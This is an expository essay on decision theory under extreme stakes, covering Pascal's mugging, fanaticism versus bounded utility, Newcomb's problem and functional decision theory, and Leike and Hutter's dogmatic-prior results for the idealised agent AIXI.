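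Yudkowsky describes how the mugger can exploit this concession. The mugger asks Pascal whether he would take the offer seriously if the sky tore open. Suppose Pascal says that he would then think the mugger as likely as not to be honest, and that this sight is a billion times more probable if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. By Bayes's theorem, Pascal's odds that the mugger is honest must already be about one in a billion. A billionth of a googolplex lives is worth far more than five dollars, so he should pay now. If his credence is low enough to justify refusing, the torn sky shouldn't convince him either.

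Yudkowsky says he would refuse now but listen carefully if the sky did open, and he admits that this is logically incoherent. His defence is that nobody has unlimited computing power, so if he saw something that his prior made almost impossible, he would conclude that he had miscalculated the prior. The mugger can then ask how probable it is that Yudkowsky has miscalculated in this case. Yudkowsky answers that we can't raise the probability of every strange claim to allow for our own mistakes, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. But if the allowance halves with each extra bit of a claim's description, the allowances can add up to no more than 1, and the allowance for a story a million bits long is still far larger than one in a googolplex.

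## The deathbed trades: the cost of refusing small chances of vast prizes

Pascal could turn the mugger away by using a bounded utility scale, or by ignoring chances as small as the one the mugger offers. But either policy would also make him refuse some trades that look excellent. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows this with a story about a person on their deathbed.

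God tells the person that there is no afterlife, but gives them a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, and then to swap that one for a ticket that gives 100 years with probability 0.999². Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

| Trades made | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
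|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | about 1 in 2 |
| 4,603 | 10⁴⁶⁰³ | about 1 in 100 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

After making 50,000 trades in an hour, the person predictably dies that night. Yet it is hard to say which trade was the mistake, since each one raised the expected years of life almost tenfold for a tiny increase in risk.

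### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how good lotteries are must accept at least one of these claims.

- **Recklessness:** however good a sure thing is, and however small a positive probability is, there is a finite prize so large that the small chance of it is better than the sure thing.
- **Timidity:** however strictly we define a slight drop in probability, there are cases where no increase in a prize, to any finite size, makes up for a slight drop in the chance of getting it.
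- **Non-transitivity:** sometimes A is better than B and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

If timidity is false, there is some slight drop in probability, say 0.1 per cent, that a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for. We can then swap any certain prize for a larger one with a 0.999 chance, then for a still larger one with a 0.998 chance, and so on until the chance is below any positive number we choose. Each lottery is better than the one before. If "better than" is transitive, the last lottery is better than the certain prize, so recklessness follows.

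Recklessness is almost exactly what other philosophers call fanaticism. The derivation doesn't rely on expected utility theory, so a person can't avoid the choice by rejecting that theory. Beckstead and Thomas say little about non-transitivity, though they think it would be fair to take their paradox as some evidence for it.

Someone who maximises expected value is fanatical exactly when value has no upper limit, which is why Aumann rejected unbounded utility. Ordinary caution about risk doesn't prevent fanaticism. In Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious person may treat a probability p as p². A one-in-a-million chance then counts as one in a trillion, but the person still prefers it to the sure good if the prize is worth two trillion times as much. The two main ways to avoid fanaticism are therefore to cap utility and to ignore small probabilities.

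### What a ceiling costs

Suppose 10¹⁰ extra years of happy life would bring a person very close to the ceiling. A fair coin decides the outcome of two options.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| Option 2 | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If 10¹⁰ years is close enough to the ceiling, the extra years in option 2 are worth less than avoiding one second of misery, so option 1 ranks higher. Confusion about tiny probabilities can't explain this result, because both outcomes have a probability of one half.

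In another example, a machine has a 0.1 chance of being switched on, and saves 1,000 people if it is. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, but the new version fails 1 per cent of the time when switched on, and then saves only 999. A second change raises the usual number to 100,000 and lowers the number saved in a failure to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people with a probability of 0.099 and otherwise nobody. Each change seems to be an improvement, but on a timid theory, saving any number of people with a probability of 0.099 might be no better than saving 1,000 with a probability of 0.1. Anyone who accepts such a theory must reject one of the changes, and so must accept that a 1-in-1,000 chance of saving one more person matters at least as much as a 99 times greater chance of saving ten times as many people.

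A ceiling on the value of the whole world also makes choices depend on things that nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that, whatever we do, n people exist in a distant galaxy with probability p. We can create people here in one of two ways.

| | Probability p | Probability q | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option B | n people there | n people here | nobody |
| Option C | n people there and N people here | nobody | nobody |

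Let p be more than a trillion times q, and let N be a trillion times n. Option C gives a far better chance of creating far more people than option B, so if creating happy people is good at all, C seems clearly better. In total, though, B gives a probability of p + q that n people exist, while C gives a slightly lower probability, p, that n + N people exist. Timidity implies that in some cases like this, the larger number doesn't make up for the slightly lower probability, so C is not better than B.

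A theory that puts a ceiling on value can still favor long shots. In one of their examples, the people of a utopia have good records of an equally happy past, but can't quite exclude a conspiracy theory that earlier generations suffered terribly and someone falsified the records. They can either give everyone alive a modest benefit, which works only if the records are true, or benefit a few people, which works only if the conspiracy theory is true. If the records are true, the world is already near the ceiling and further benefits add almost nothing. A theory with a ceiling can therefore recommend the option that depends on the conspiracy theory.

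A defender could set the ceiling so high that everyday choices never come near it. This works better for one person's years of life than for the value of the world, because the universe may already contain enough happy lives to exceed any ceiling we would think to choose. Limits on badness are also harder to believe in than limits on goodness, because another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it.

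### What ignoring small chances costs

Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714 that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Under the simplest version of this rule, the value of an offer depends on how finely we describe its outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, so the offer looks excellent. But those years could go in countless ways, and if we list each one separately, each might fall below the threshold, which would make the same offer worthless.

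Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking a lottery's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the two ends, except to break ties. This removes the problem about descriptions but not the problems with the threshold. If a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is a trillionth of a per cent below the threshold, it is no better than a chance just above the threshold of creating one life. The rule also comes very close to fanaticism. If the threshold is 0.00001 and value has no ceiling, any sure good is worse than a 0.000011 chance of some large enough finite prize.

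Christiano points out that ignoring small chances conflicts with dominance even in simple cases. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1,000. A 1-in-500 chance of saving a million people is better than saving one person for certain. Now suppose that either plan will go ahead only if two fair coins both land heads. The chance of saving a million falls to 1 in 2,000, so the rule ignores it, and the plan to save one person becomes the better one, even though the coins affect both plans equally.

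Nicholas Smith defends a threshold on the grounds that no rule of choice can demand perfect precision. He argues that if we may ignore outcomes of probability zero, we may also ignore those with a probability below some small margin, ε. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) replies that, by the same reasoning, the new rule would need a margin of its own. We could then ignore outcomes with a probability below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all outcomes, so the argument proves too much. Smith seems to prefer a version in which the margin varies from one lottery to another, which avoids this result but doesn't rule out fanaticism.

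Bradley Monton gives a different reason for ignoring small chances. Maximising expected value does best on average over a very long run, but a person lives only once and will never face enough one-in-a-trillion gambles to win any. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for someone thinking about their own life but weaker in ethics, since how well the world goes depends on the choices of a great many people, and some of their unlikely gambles will succeed.

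### The case for fanaticism

Wilkinson argues that we should accept fanaticism. In his main example, Dyson's Wager, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that would certainly prevent one death from malaria, or on research into an exotic form of matter that has a minute probability of supporting infinitely many happy lives in the far future. Wilkinson admits that his intuition favours the bednets, but he doubts that intuitions about small probabilities deserve much weight. In one experiment, jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was 1 in 100 as when it was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss.

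His positive arguments include a version of the deathbed trades and a principle he calls scale independence. If one lottery is at least as good as another, it should remain so when every value in both is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose someone holds that a chance ε of a prize, however large, is never better than 100 units for certain. Scale independence then commits them to saying the same about every smaller sure amount above zero.

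- Perhaps a chance ε of a big enough prize is better than 1 unit for certain. If we multiply everything by 100, the gamble must lose to 100 units for certain, so the ranking depends on scale.
- Perhaps a chance ε of any prize is never better than any sure amount, however small. Then, as in the deathbed story, the switch must happen somewhere between ε and 1. There will be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that an astronomical prize at the lower one is no better than a speck of value at the higher one.

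People who accept a ceiling on utility will choose dependence on scale. Wilkinson objects that this makes sense for money or apples, which become less useful the more one has, but not for moral value, because each extra unit of value is by definition an equal improvement. This objection is strong against someone who shares Wilkinson's assumption that the value of happy lives adds up without limit, but weaker against someone who thinks that value itself approaches a ceiling as lives are added.

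His remaining arguments rely, as Tarsney's theory does, on uncertainty about the rest of the world. Suppose a donor cares about the total value in all of history and is very unsure how much there was in ancient Egypt. If each added unit, up to 10 million, raises the chance of reaching a given total by one in a billion, then a one-in-a-million chance of adding 10 million units raises it by

$$10^{-6}\times\left(10^{7}\times10^{-9}\right)=10^{-8}$$

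which is ten times as much as adding 1 unit for certain. If the uncertainty is broad enough for the gamble to come out ahead at every level, even a person who rejects fanaticism must prefer it. But they would refuse the same gamble if they knew what had happened in Egypt. Their choice therefore depends on how much they know about events that it can't affect.

Wilkinson then moves the uncertainty to the ancient Indus Valley, where archaeologists still have much to learn. Suppose years of research would reveal exactly how much value existed there. The donor prefers the gamble now but knows they would stop preferring it whatever the research revealed. Wilkinson thinks it is deeply irrational to keep a preference that one knows any possible discovery would overturn.

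*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines this Indology argument together with Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant galaxies. The Indology argument seems to rely on the general principle that if people know what they would judge after learning more, they should judge that way now. Fanatics break this principle too. Suppose a fanatic has two separate tickets for the St Petersburg game. Whatever the first ticket pays will be finite, and the fanatic would rather have the second ticket, still unplayed, than any finite amount. The principle then implies that the second ticket is already better than the first, but the same reasoning implies that the first is better than the second, which is a contradiction.

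A fanatic could limit the principle to lotteries that don't have this odd feature. But the uncertainty in Wilkinson's illustration follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no expected value. A restriction that avoids the contradiction might therefore also exclude Wilkinson's example.

### What fanaticism costs

Beckstead and Thomas show that the problem with the St Petersburg tickets affects every fanatic, including those who reject expected utility. For any prize x₀, fanaticism implies that there is a prize x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, a prize x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃ and so on. It is at least as good as a 1/4 chance of x₂ with nothing otherwise, so it is better than x₁. By the same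 reasoning, it is better than every other prize it could give. So if one lottery is better than another whenever it is better than every possible outcome of the other, this lottery is better than itself.

Fanaticism about finite prizes also leads to Pascal's conclusion about infinite ones. A fanatic prefers a tiny chance of some enormous finite prize to any sure good. An infinite prize would be better still, so the fanatic prefers any chance of infinite value to any finite good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a distant civilisation that is almost sure that infinite value is impossible. It can build a utopia or spend its resources looking for a way to create infinite value. Fanatics would probably choose the search, and they would continue until they were completely certain it would fail.

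Even a person who thinks fanaticism is probably false may have to act on it. Suppose somebody divides their credence among several theories of value, each with its own utility function, and treats uncertainty about theories like any other uncertainty. If they also follow the theories whenever all of them agree, a theorem by John Harsanyi implies that their own utility function is a weighted sum

$$u=\alpha_1u_1+\alpha_2u_2+\cdots+\alpha_nu_n$$

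in which every weight is positive. If one of these functions has no upper limit, the sum will normally have none either, however small that function's weight is. One could avoid this by following only the theory one finds most likely. But that would mean ignoring every other theory, even when the favourite is indifferent and all the others agree.

### A lottery that is worse than itself

In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Christiano turns these problems into a short proof. He assumes an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, so that a 50% chance of the next prize, with nothing otherwise, is better than getting the current prize for certain. He also assumes dominance, and that no lottery is worse than itself. He doesn't assume transitivity, or that people can compare every pair of lotteries.

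One lottery pays nothing with probability 1/2, a prize of 1 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, 9 with probability 1/16, and so on. Each further prize is three times as large and half as likely.

| Share of the probability | First description | Second description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | nothing | an even chance of nothing or 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | an even chance of nothing or 3 |
| 1/8 | 3 | an even chance of nothing or 9 |
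| 1/16 | 9 | an even chance of nothing or 27 |
| … | … | … |

In every row, the second description gives something better than the first, so by dominance the second lottery is better. But both columns describe the same lottery, because each prize has the same probability in both. For example, the chance of winning 3 in the second column is half of 1/4, which is 1/8, as in the first. The lottery is therefore worse than itself. The proof never adds up the values of the prizes, so it doesn't depend on rearranging an infinite sum, which can change the total, as in the Pasadena game.

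Christiano's version for unlimited gains and losses needs a weaker form of dominance: if every lottery in a mixture is worse than the status quo, so is the mixture, and the same holds for "better". Consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of gaining 1, a 1/4 chance of losing 3, a 1/8 chance of gaining 9, a 1/16 chance of losing 27 and so on.

- Pair the gain of 1 with the loss of 3, the gain of 9 with the loss of 27, and so on. Within each pair, the gain is twice as likely but the loss is three times as large. Every pair is worse than the status quo, so the whole lottery is worse.
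- Leave the gain of 1 by itself, then pair the loss of 3 with the gain of 9, the loss of 27 with the gain of 81, and so on. Now the loss is twice as likely but the gain is three times as large. Every part is better than the status quo, so the whole lottery is better.

### The ways out

Giving up transitivity blocks the argument about the deathbed trades, but not Christiano's proof. Suppose a person would always accept a 0.1 per cent risk of getting nothing in order to multiply a sure prize by ten. Imagine a lottery that gives nothing with probability 0.001, one year with probability 0.001 × 0.999, ten years with probability 0.001 × 0.999², and so on. Now suppose each outcome, including nothing, is replaced with a 0.999 chance of the next one up and a 0.001 chance of nothing. This person thinks every replacement is an improvement, but the new lottery has exactly the same probabilities as the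 old one.

Bounded utility blocks both of Christiano's proofs, because a series of prizes that more than double in value must eventually pass any ceiling. A person who accepts a ceiling can keep transitivity, dominance and ordinary probabilities. The resulting verdicts about the coin, the distant galaxy and the utopia are strange but consistent with one another, which is the best argument for bounding utility. The weakness of this approach is that people don't choose their values to make a theory consistent. Someone who sincerely thinks a second billion happy lives is worth as much as the first now has a reason to wish they thought otherwise, but the proofs don't show that they are wrong about the lives.

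Such a person could give up dominance for lotteries with infinitely many parts and keep it for all others. There is some reason to do this, since people find dominance obvious by thinking about simple cases. One way is to treat all lotteries of infinite value as incomparable, but then doubling the chance of every good outcome in such a lottery doesn't make it better. The consequences are harder to accept when losses as well as gains are unlimited. If a machine were going to choose one of infinitely many gambles for you, and you would pay to avoid whichever one it chose, you would have to say that this gives you no reason to avoid the machine.

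Another possibility is to allow only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, which rules out the lotteries used in the proofs. But a person can usually think of a universe larger than any on their list, and would have to give it a probability of zero. If there are only finitely many possible outcomes in total, one of them is the best, so utility is bounded. Christiano also considers allowing infinitely many possible decisions, each with finitely many outcomes. He objects that how parents raise a child may affect what the child does in any of those decisions, so the parents' choice seems to have infinitely many possible outcomes. Garrabrant's proposal, to allow infinitely many outcomes but make the vast ones improbable enough, avoids this difficulty, though it lets values influence beliefs about the facts.

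Christiano would himself give up unbounded utility. For people who can't, his original post suggests giving up preferences over probability distributions altogether. He points out that people only ever choose between uncertain situations, never between bare lists of probabilities and prizes, and that there might be some other way to represent that uncertainty. He doesn't say what it would be. Anyone who did this would also lose the expected-utility argument for paying the mugger or funding the research in Dyson's Wager.

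## Predictors and punishers that can be built against any policy

Every argument so far has used infinite or unbounded value. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, involves ordinary sums of money and relies instead on an agent with extraordinary powers.

### Newcomb's problem

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives this version. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing, and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. Nothing the person does now can change what is in the boxes.

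Decision theorists disagree about which probabilities belong in the expected utility. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the person performs the act. If we count one dollar as one unit of utility, this gives

- one-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000
- two-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. Let q be the person's credence that the opaque box is full. Neither act changes what is in the box, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore better by $1,000 whatever q is.

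The predictor only needs to be slightly better than chance. If she is right with probability r, evidential decision theory favours one-boxing whenever 1,000,000r is greater than 1,000,000(1 − r) + 1,000, which simplifies to r > 0.5005.

### The argument from riches

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, so one-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so clever. Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* treats this as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of evidential decision theory, who one-box, end up richer on average, and the proposed explanation is that the theory gives them rational advice.

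The philosopher David Lewis, a two-boxer, had a different explanation. He wrote in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that the "riches were reserved for the irrational", so there was no million for him to take by the time he chose.

Wells supports this reply with a problem he calls Bluecomb. The boxes are the same, but an observer fills the opaque box for people who seem to have blue eyes. Each month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and makes $1 million, while green-eyed Green takes both and makes $1,000. Blue is richer, but he leaves $1,000 behind each time, and Green could not have done any better. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem has the same flaw. The predictor might use a brain scan to look for a property common among one-boxers, and people with that property would then get a better set of boxes.

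Unlike in Newcomb's problem, Blue's choice gives him no further evidence about the opaque box, because he already knows his eye colour. He should therefore take both boxes even under evidential decision theory.

Wells also uses the argument from riches against one-boxers. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000. A person can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, taking it for free gains $1,000 and paying for it loses $2,000. A predictor who has foreseen the choice then sets a light.

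| | Predicted to take it for free | Predicted to pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | light on | a coin toss decides |
| Bill in the box | a coin toss decides | light off |

The person can look at the light or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it. Assume that the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on, someone who pays for the box must have a cheque in it, so evidential decision theory values paying for the box at $3,000 and taking it for free at about $2,667. If the light is off, paying for the box loses about $3,667 and taking it for free loses $4,000. A follower of evidential decision theory who looks will therefore pay $3,000 for a box she could take for free, whether the light is on or off. Since she can foresee this, she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, which loses her $1,000 on average. A follower of causal decision theory looks, takes the box for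 free and makes $1,000 on average. A fair coin fixed the contents for both of them, so unequal opportunities can't explain the difference in their results.

### Predictors made to order

*Functional Decision Theory* proposes a theory meant to do better than both causal and evidential decision theory. A person who follows it treats a decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would lead to the best result, given that a predictor may have modelled the same procedure. This leads to one-boxing. The theory also avoids a well-known mistake of evidential decision theory. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theory recommends against smoking because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Functional decision theory recommends smoking, since the lesion doesn't depend on any model of what the person will decide.

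It is easy to invent a world in which followers of any given theory do badly. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, a forum post from June 2026, imagines a law under which the government tortures everyone who believes functional decision theory. The obvious answer is that we could describe a being who murders the followers of any other theory and rewards everyone else. Defenders of utilitarianism make the same complaint about some thought experiments against their view. A story in which a passing motorist rescues every stranded driver except the utilitarians would work just as well against any other moral theory. Changing which theory's followers are punished resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager, with a predictor instead of a god.

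Yudkowsky and Soares accept this point. Their example is "alphabetical decision theory", which picks whichever act comes first in the alphabet. It does very well if a reliable predictor rewards exactly the people who follow it and punishes everyone else, but nobody would adopt it for that reason. So one story in which a theory's followers get rich is not evidence for the theory. A two-boxer can say that Newcomb's problem is another such story, designed to reward one-boxers.

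### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's problem is fair. They call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. A predictor who scanned people's brains and punished those who use causal decision theory would be unfair. Newcomb's predictor gives the million to anyone who predictably takes one box, however they reach that decision. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* states a similar condition, under which a predictor may simulate a person's actions but has no information about the person's decision theory.

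Wells wouldn't call the problem fair, because some people face a full box when they choose and others face an empty one. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents this dispute as a dialogue. A one-boxer says that long-run riches are evidence of rationality if people face the same choice repeatedly and always choose the same way. A two-boxer objects that this compares people who had different opportunities.

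The two sides disagree about what counts as the same opportunity. If it means the same contents in the boxes, a two-boxer always does $1,000 better than a one-boxer. If it means the same predictor with the same policy, one-boxers do far better. Causal decision theory holds the contents fixed when it compares acts and evidential decision theory doesn't, so each definition already favours one of the theories. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, similarly argues that saying functional decision theory gets more utility in the standard cases begs the question, because followers of each theory claim that their own choice has the higher expected utility.

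MacAskill also points out that a predictor needn't model anyone's reasoning. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, the predictor could check only nationality. She would then be rewarding people for being Scottish, which looks much more like Bluecomb. Still, a success rate of 51 per cent would be enough to create a Newcomb problem for someone who didn't know which group they belonged to. Many cases fall between checking nationality and simulating a whole mind, and the definition of fairness doesn't include a cutoff for when a problem stops being fair.

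### What a predictor can't do

Lewis found a limit on predictors designed to target a particular policy. Suppose a predictor convincingly announces that she will leave a million for people she expects to make whichever choice evidential decision theory condemns.

- If the theory condemns one-boxing, then one-boxing is strong evidence of a million, so the theory recommends it.
- If the theory condemns two-boxing, then two-boxing is strong evidence of a million, so the theory recommends that.
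- If the theory condemns neither, she never leaves a million. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, so the theory condemns one-boxing after all.

Each case contradicts itself, so no predictor can carry out this policy openly. Lewis had hoped to show that everyone must admit that a predictor can reward irrational choices, whatever rationality turns out to be. Instead, he found that one-boxers can consistently deny this, and he called the dispute a standoff.

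But a predictor can get round this limit by modelling someone other than the person who is choosing. Suppose a person may take one of ten boxes. For any decision theory X, the predictor can work out how a typical follower of X would choose in this problem, and put a prize in the box that such a person is least likely to take, using the lowest-numbered box if several tie. A follower of X who chooses in the typical way has at most a 10 per cent chance of winning, because the least likely of ten boxes can't have a higher probability than that. A follower of another theory can repeat the predictor's calculation and take the prize.

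The payoff here depends only on which box a person takes, so the problem seems fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) gives a general recipe for such problems. If the recipe works, no theory can guarantee that its followers do at least as well as everyone else in every "fair" problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar game in a footnote, one that punishes anyone who acts as a functional decision theorist would. They think we should compare a functional decision theorist in this game with a causal decision theorist in the matching game, which punishes anyone who acts as a causal decision theorist would. But they don't know of a principled way to find the matching game in general. We could also ban predictors that simulate a particular theory, but a program might reproduce a theory's choices without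 containing a label identifying the theory.

In MacAskill's main example, which doesn't need a copy, a person chooses between two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb if a predictor expected the person to take Right. The predictor is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The person finds a bomb in Left and a note saying that the predictor expected them to take Right. Functional decision theory still recommends taking Left and burning to death, because people who would take Left almost never find a bomb there. MacAskill thinks no acceptable theory could recommend this.

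Suppose burning to death is as bad as losing $10 billion. Someone with a policy of taking Left loses on average

$$10^{-24}\times 10^{10}=10^{-14}$$

dollars, while someone with a policy of taking Right always loses $100. Among everyone who meets this predictor, the people who would take Left do better. Among those who actually find the bomb, they do far worse. Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of agents, replied to MacAskill that we should judge policies by their expected utility under the prior for the whole problem, before anyone sees a bomb. This gives "doing best" a definite meaning, but the answer then depends on the prior.

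### AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove how much can depend on it. Their subject is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI acts, and its environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. AIXI discounts later rewards so that they have a finite total weight. If γₜ is the weight of the reward rₜ at step t, and Γ is the sum of all the weights, then the value of a policy π in an environment ν is

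$$V_\nu^\pi=\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_1r_1+\gamma_2r_2+\gamma_3r_3+\cdots\right]$$

where 𝔼 stands for the expected value. Dividing by Γ keeps the result between 0 and 1.

AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in. It starts with a universal prior over computable environments, in which each environment ν has the weight w(ν). (More precisely, the class includes every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.) The average of all these environments under the prior is the universal mixture, ξ. The value of a policy in the mixture is

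$$V_\xi^\pi=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V_\nu^\pi$$

and AIXI is the policy that makes this as large as possible after every history, updating the weights by Bayes's theorem as it goes. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed using this same number as a measure of any agent's intelligence. AIXI gets the highest score by definition. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score, but researchers still use both as an ideal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, treats AIXI as the upper bound on intelligence by this measure.

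### The dogmatic prior

For any computable policy π, even a foolish one such as doing nothing, Leike and Hutter build a universal prior that makes AIXI follow π as long as π's expected reward stays above some small amount ε.

They start with the environment ν, which behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ while the agent follows π. After the first act that π wouldn't have chosen, ν pays 0 for ever. They then mix it with ξ:

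$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

ξ′ is still a universal mixture, because every environment with a positive weight in ξ keeps a positive weight. The weights add up to less than 1, which the theory allows, and only their relative sizes affect the choice.

Let ε be 0.01. The weights of ν and ξ are then 0.5 and 0.005, a ratio of 100 to 1, so ν has 100/101 of the total. Suppose the agent has followed π so far, and that continuing to follow it has a value v > 0.01 in ξ.

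| Part of the mixture | Share of the weight | Value of following π | Value of deviating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν (punishes deviation) | about 0.9901 | v | 0 |
| ξ (the original mixture) | about 0.0099 | v | at most 1 |
| Both together | 1 | v, which is more than 0.01 | at most about 0.0099 |

Following π is therefore better than any deviation. For example, suppose π has a value of 0.02 in the original mixture and another policy has a value of 0.9. AIXI would switch to the other policy under the original prior, but under the dogmatic prior switching has a value of only about 0.0099 × 0.9, or 0.009, so AIXI stays with π.

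Experience doesn't weaken the threat. By Bayes's theorem, the odds of ν against ξ after a history h are

$$\frac{0.5}{0.005}\times\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

where ν(h) and ξ(h) are the probabilities that the two assign to what the agent has observed. As long as the agent follows π, these probabilities are equal, because ν copies ξ. The second fraction is always 1 and the odds stay at 100 to 1, even after a million steps. Only a deviation could show whether the threat is real, and the agent never deviates while π seems to be worth more than 0.01. If its prospects under π fall below that, it may have little enough to lose to try something else.

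Every reward in this proof already lies between 0 and 1, and the punishment is the lowest reward, so bounding utility doesn't block it. A bound does protect the agent from threats it thinks very unlikely, since a one-in-a-million chance of punishment can reduce the value of an act by at most a millionth. But the dogmatic prior makes the threat about 99 per cent likely. The definition of a universal prior allows that credence, even though it seems absurd for an arbitrary policy.

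The punisher also responds only to what the agent does, without having to read minds or make predictions, so its payoffs would pass Yudkowsky and Soares's test. If the punisher isn't real, the problem fails their other condition, that the agent's beliefs are accurate, but the agent can't find this out while it follows π.

Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves the theorem differently. It gives each environment a twin that behaves identically until the agent deviates from the given policy, and gives no reward after that. It then puts much more weight on the twin than on the original.

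### Scores that any policy can win

The dogmatic prior also undermines the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. The intelligence score depends on a universal prior, and AIXI gets the top score only if it uses the same one. An AIXI with a badly chosen prior can get almost the lowest possible score.

We can also keep AIXI as it is and change the prior used to compute its score. Suppose AIXI's first act is to press the left button, and an environment gives a reward of 0 forever to any agent that presses left first and 1 forever to every other agent. If this environment has 99.9 per cent of the prior's weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001 and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some universal prior gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like.

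They also construct a prior that makes every policy equally good for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of steps. Suppose the agent has one step and two buttons. For each program that rewards pressing left, the machine that defines the prior runs another program of the same length that gives the same reward for pressing right. The two programs have equal weight, so the buttons have equal expected reward. Critics of Pascal's wager wanted rival gods to cancel exactly like this, but the cancellation here requires a machine designed to produce it. With more steps, each program needs an extra bit for every step, and the policies are no longer equally good if the agent starts to care about a longer future.

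Pareto optimality is a standard that doesn't depend on a prior. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the standard gives no reason to prefer AIXI.

1. Suppose a challenger does at least as well as π everywhere and better somewhere.
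2. The two policies must then act differently after some history, at a point where later rewards still count.
3. Build an environment that reproduces this history and then looks at the next act. If it is the one π would choose, the environment pays 1 for ever. Otherwise it pays 0 for ever.
4. In this environment π does better than the challenger, which contradicts the first step.

Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". They are computable even if π isn't, because a program needs to store only one finite history and one act. Every policy has buddy environments, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

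### Looking for a natural prior

One could object that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Their theorem shows only that using a universal prior doesn't rule out this trap. A sensibly designed agent might still avoid it. To exclude such priors, we would need a definition of a natural universal machine.

The choice of machine matters much less for prediction. When somebody uses Solomonoff's prior to predict a computable string, changing the machine changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. The next symbol appears whatever the person predicted, so they soon get evidence against a bad prior. But an agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own policy correctly, but it may never learn what would have happened under a different one.

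In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find natural universal machines by looking for a stable distribution that gives more weight to machines others can easily simulate, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that can translate programs to and from some reference machine with a few extra bits. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs at most 7 extra bits to run programs written for the original machine. The reference machine can simulate the dogmatic one with a program that includes a description of π, and that description is short if π is a simple policy such as doing nothing. A limit on translation length might therefore let in some dogmatic machines, and someone would still have to choose the reference machine.

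### Making the agent explore

The other remedy is to make the agent try actions that look bad under its prior. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, explains that a Bayesian agent eventually decides that its current policy is good enough and that it would expect to lose more than it gained by exploring further. On a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI with a dogmatic prior can stay with a policy that gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

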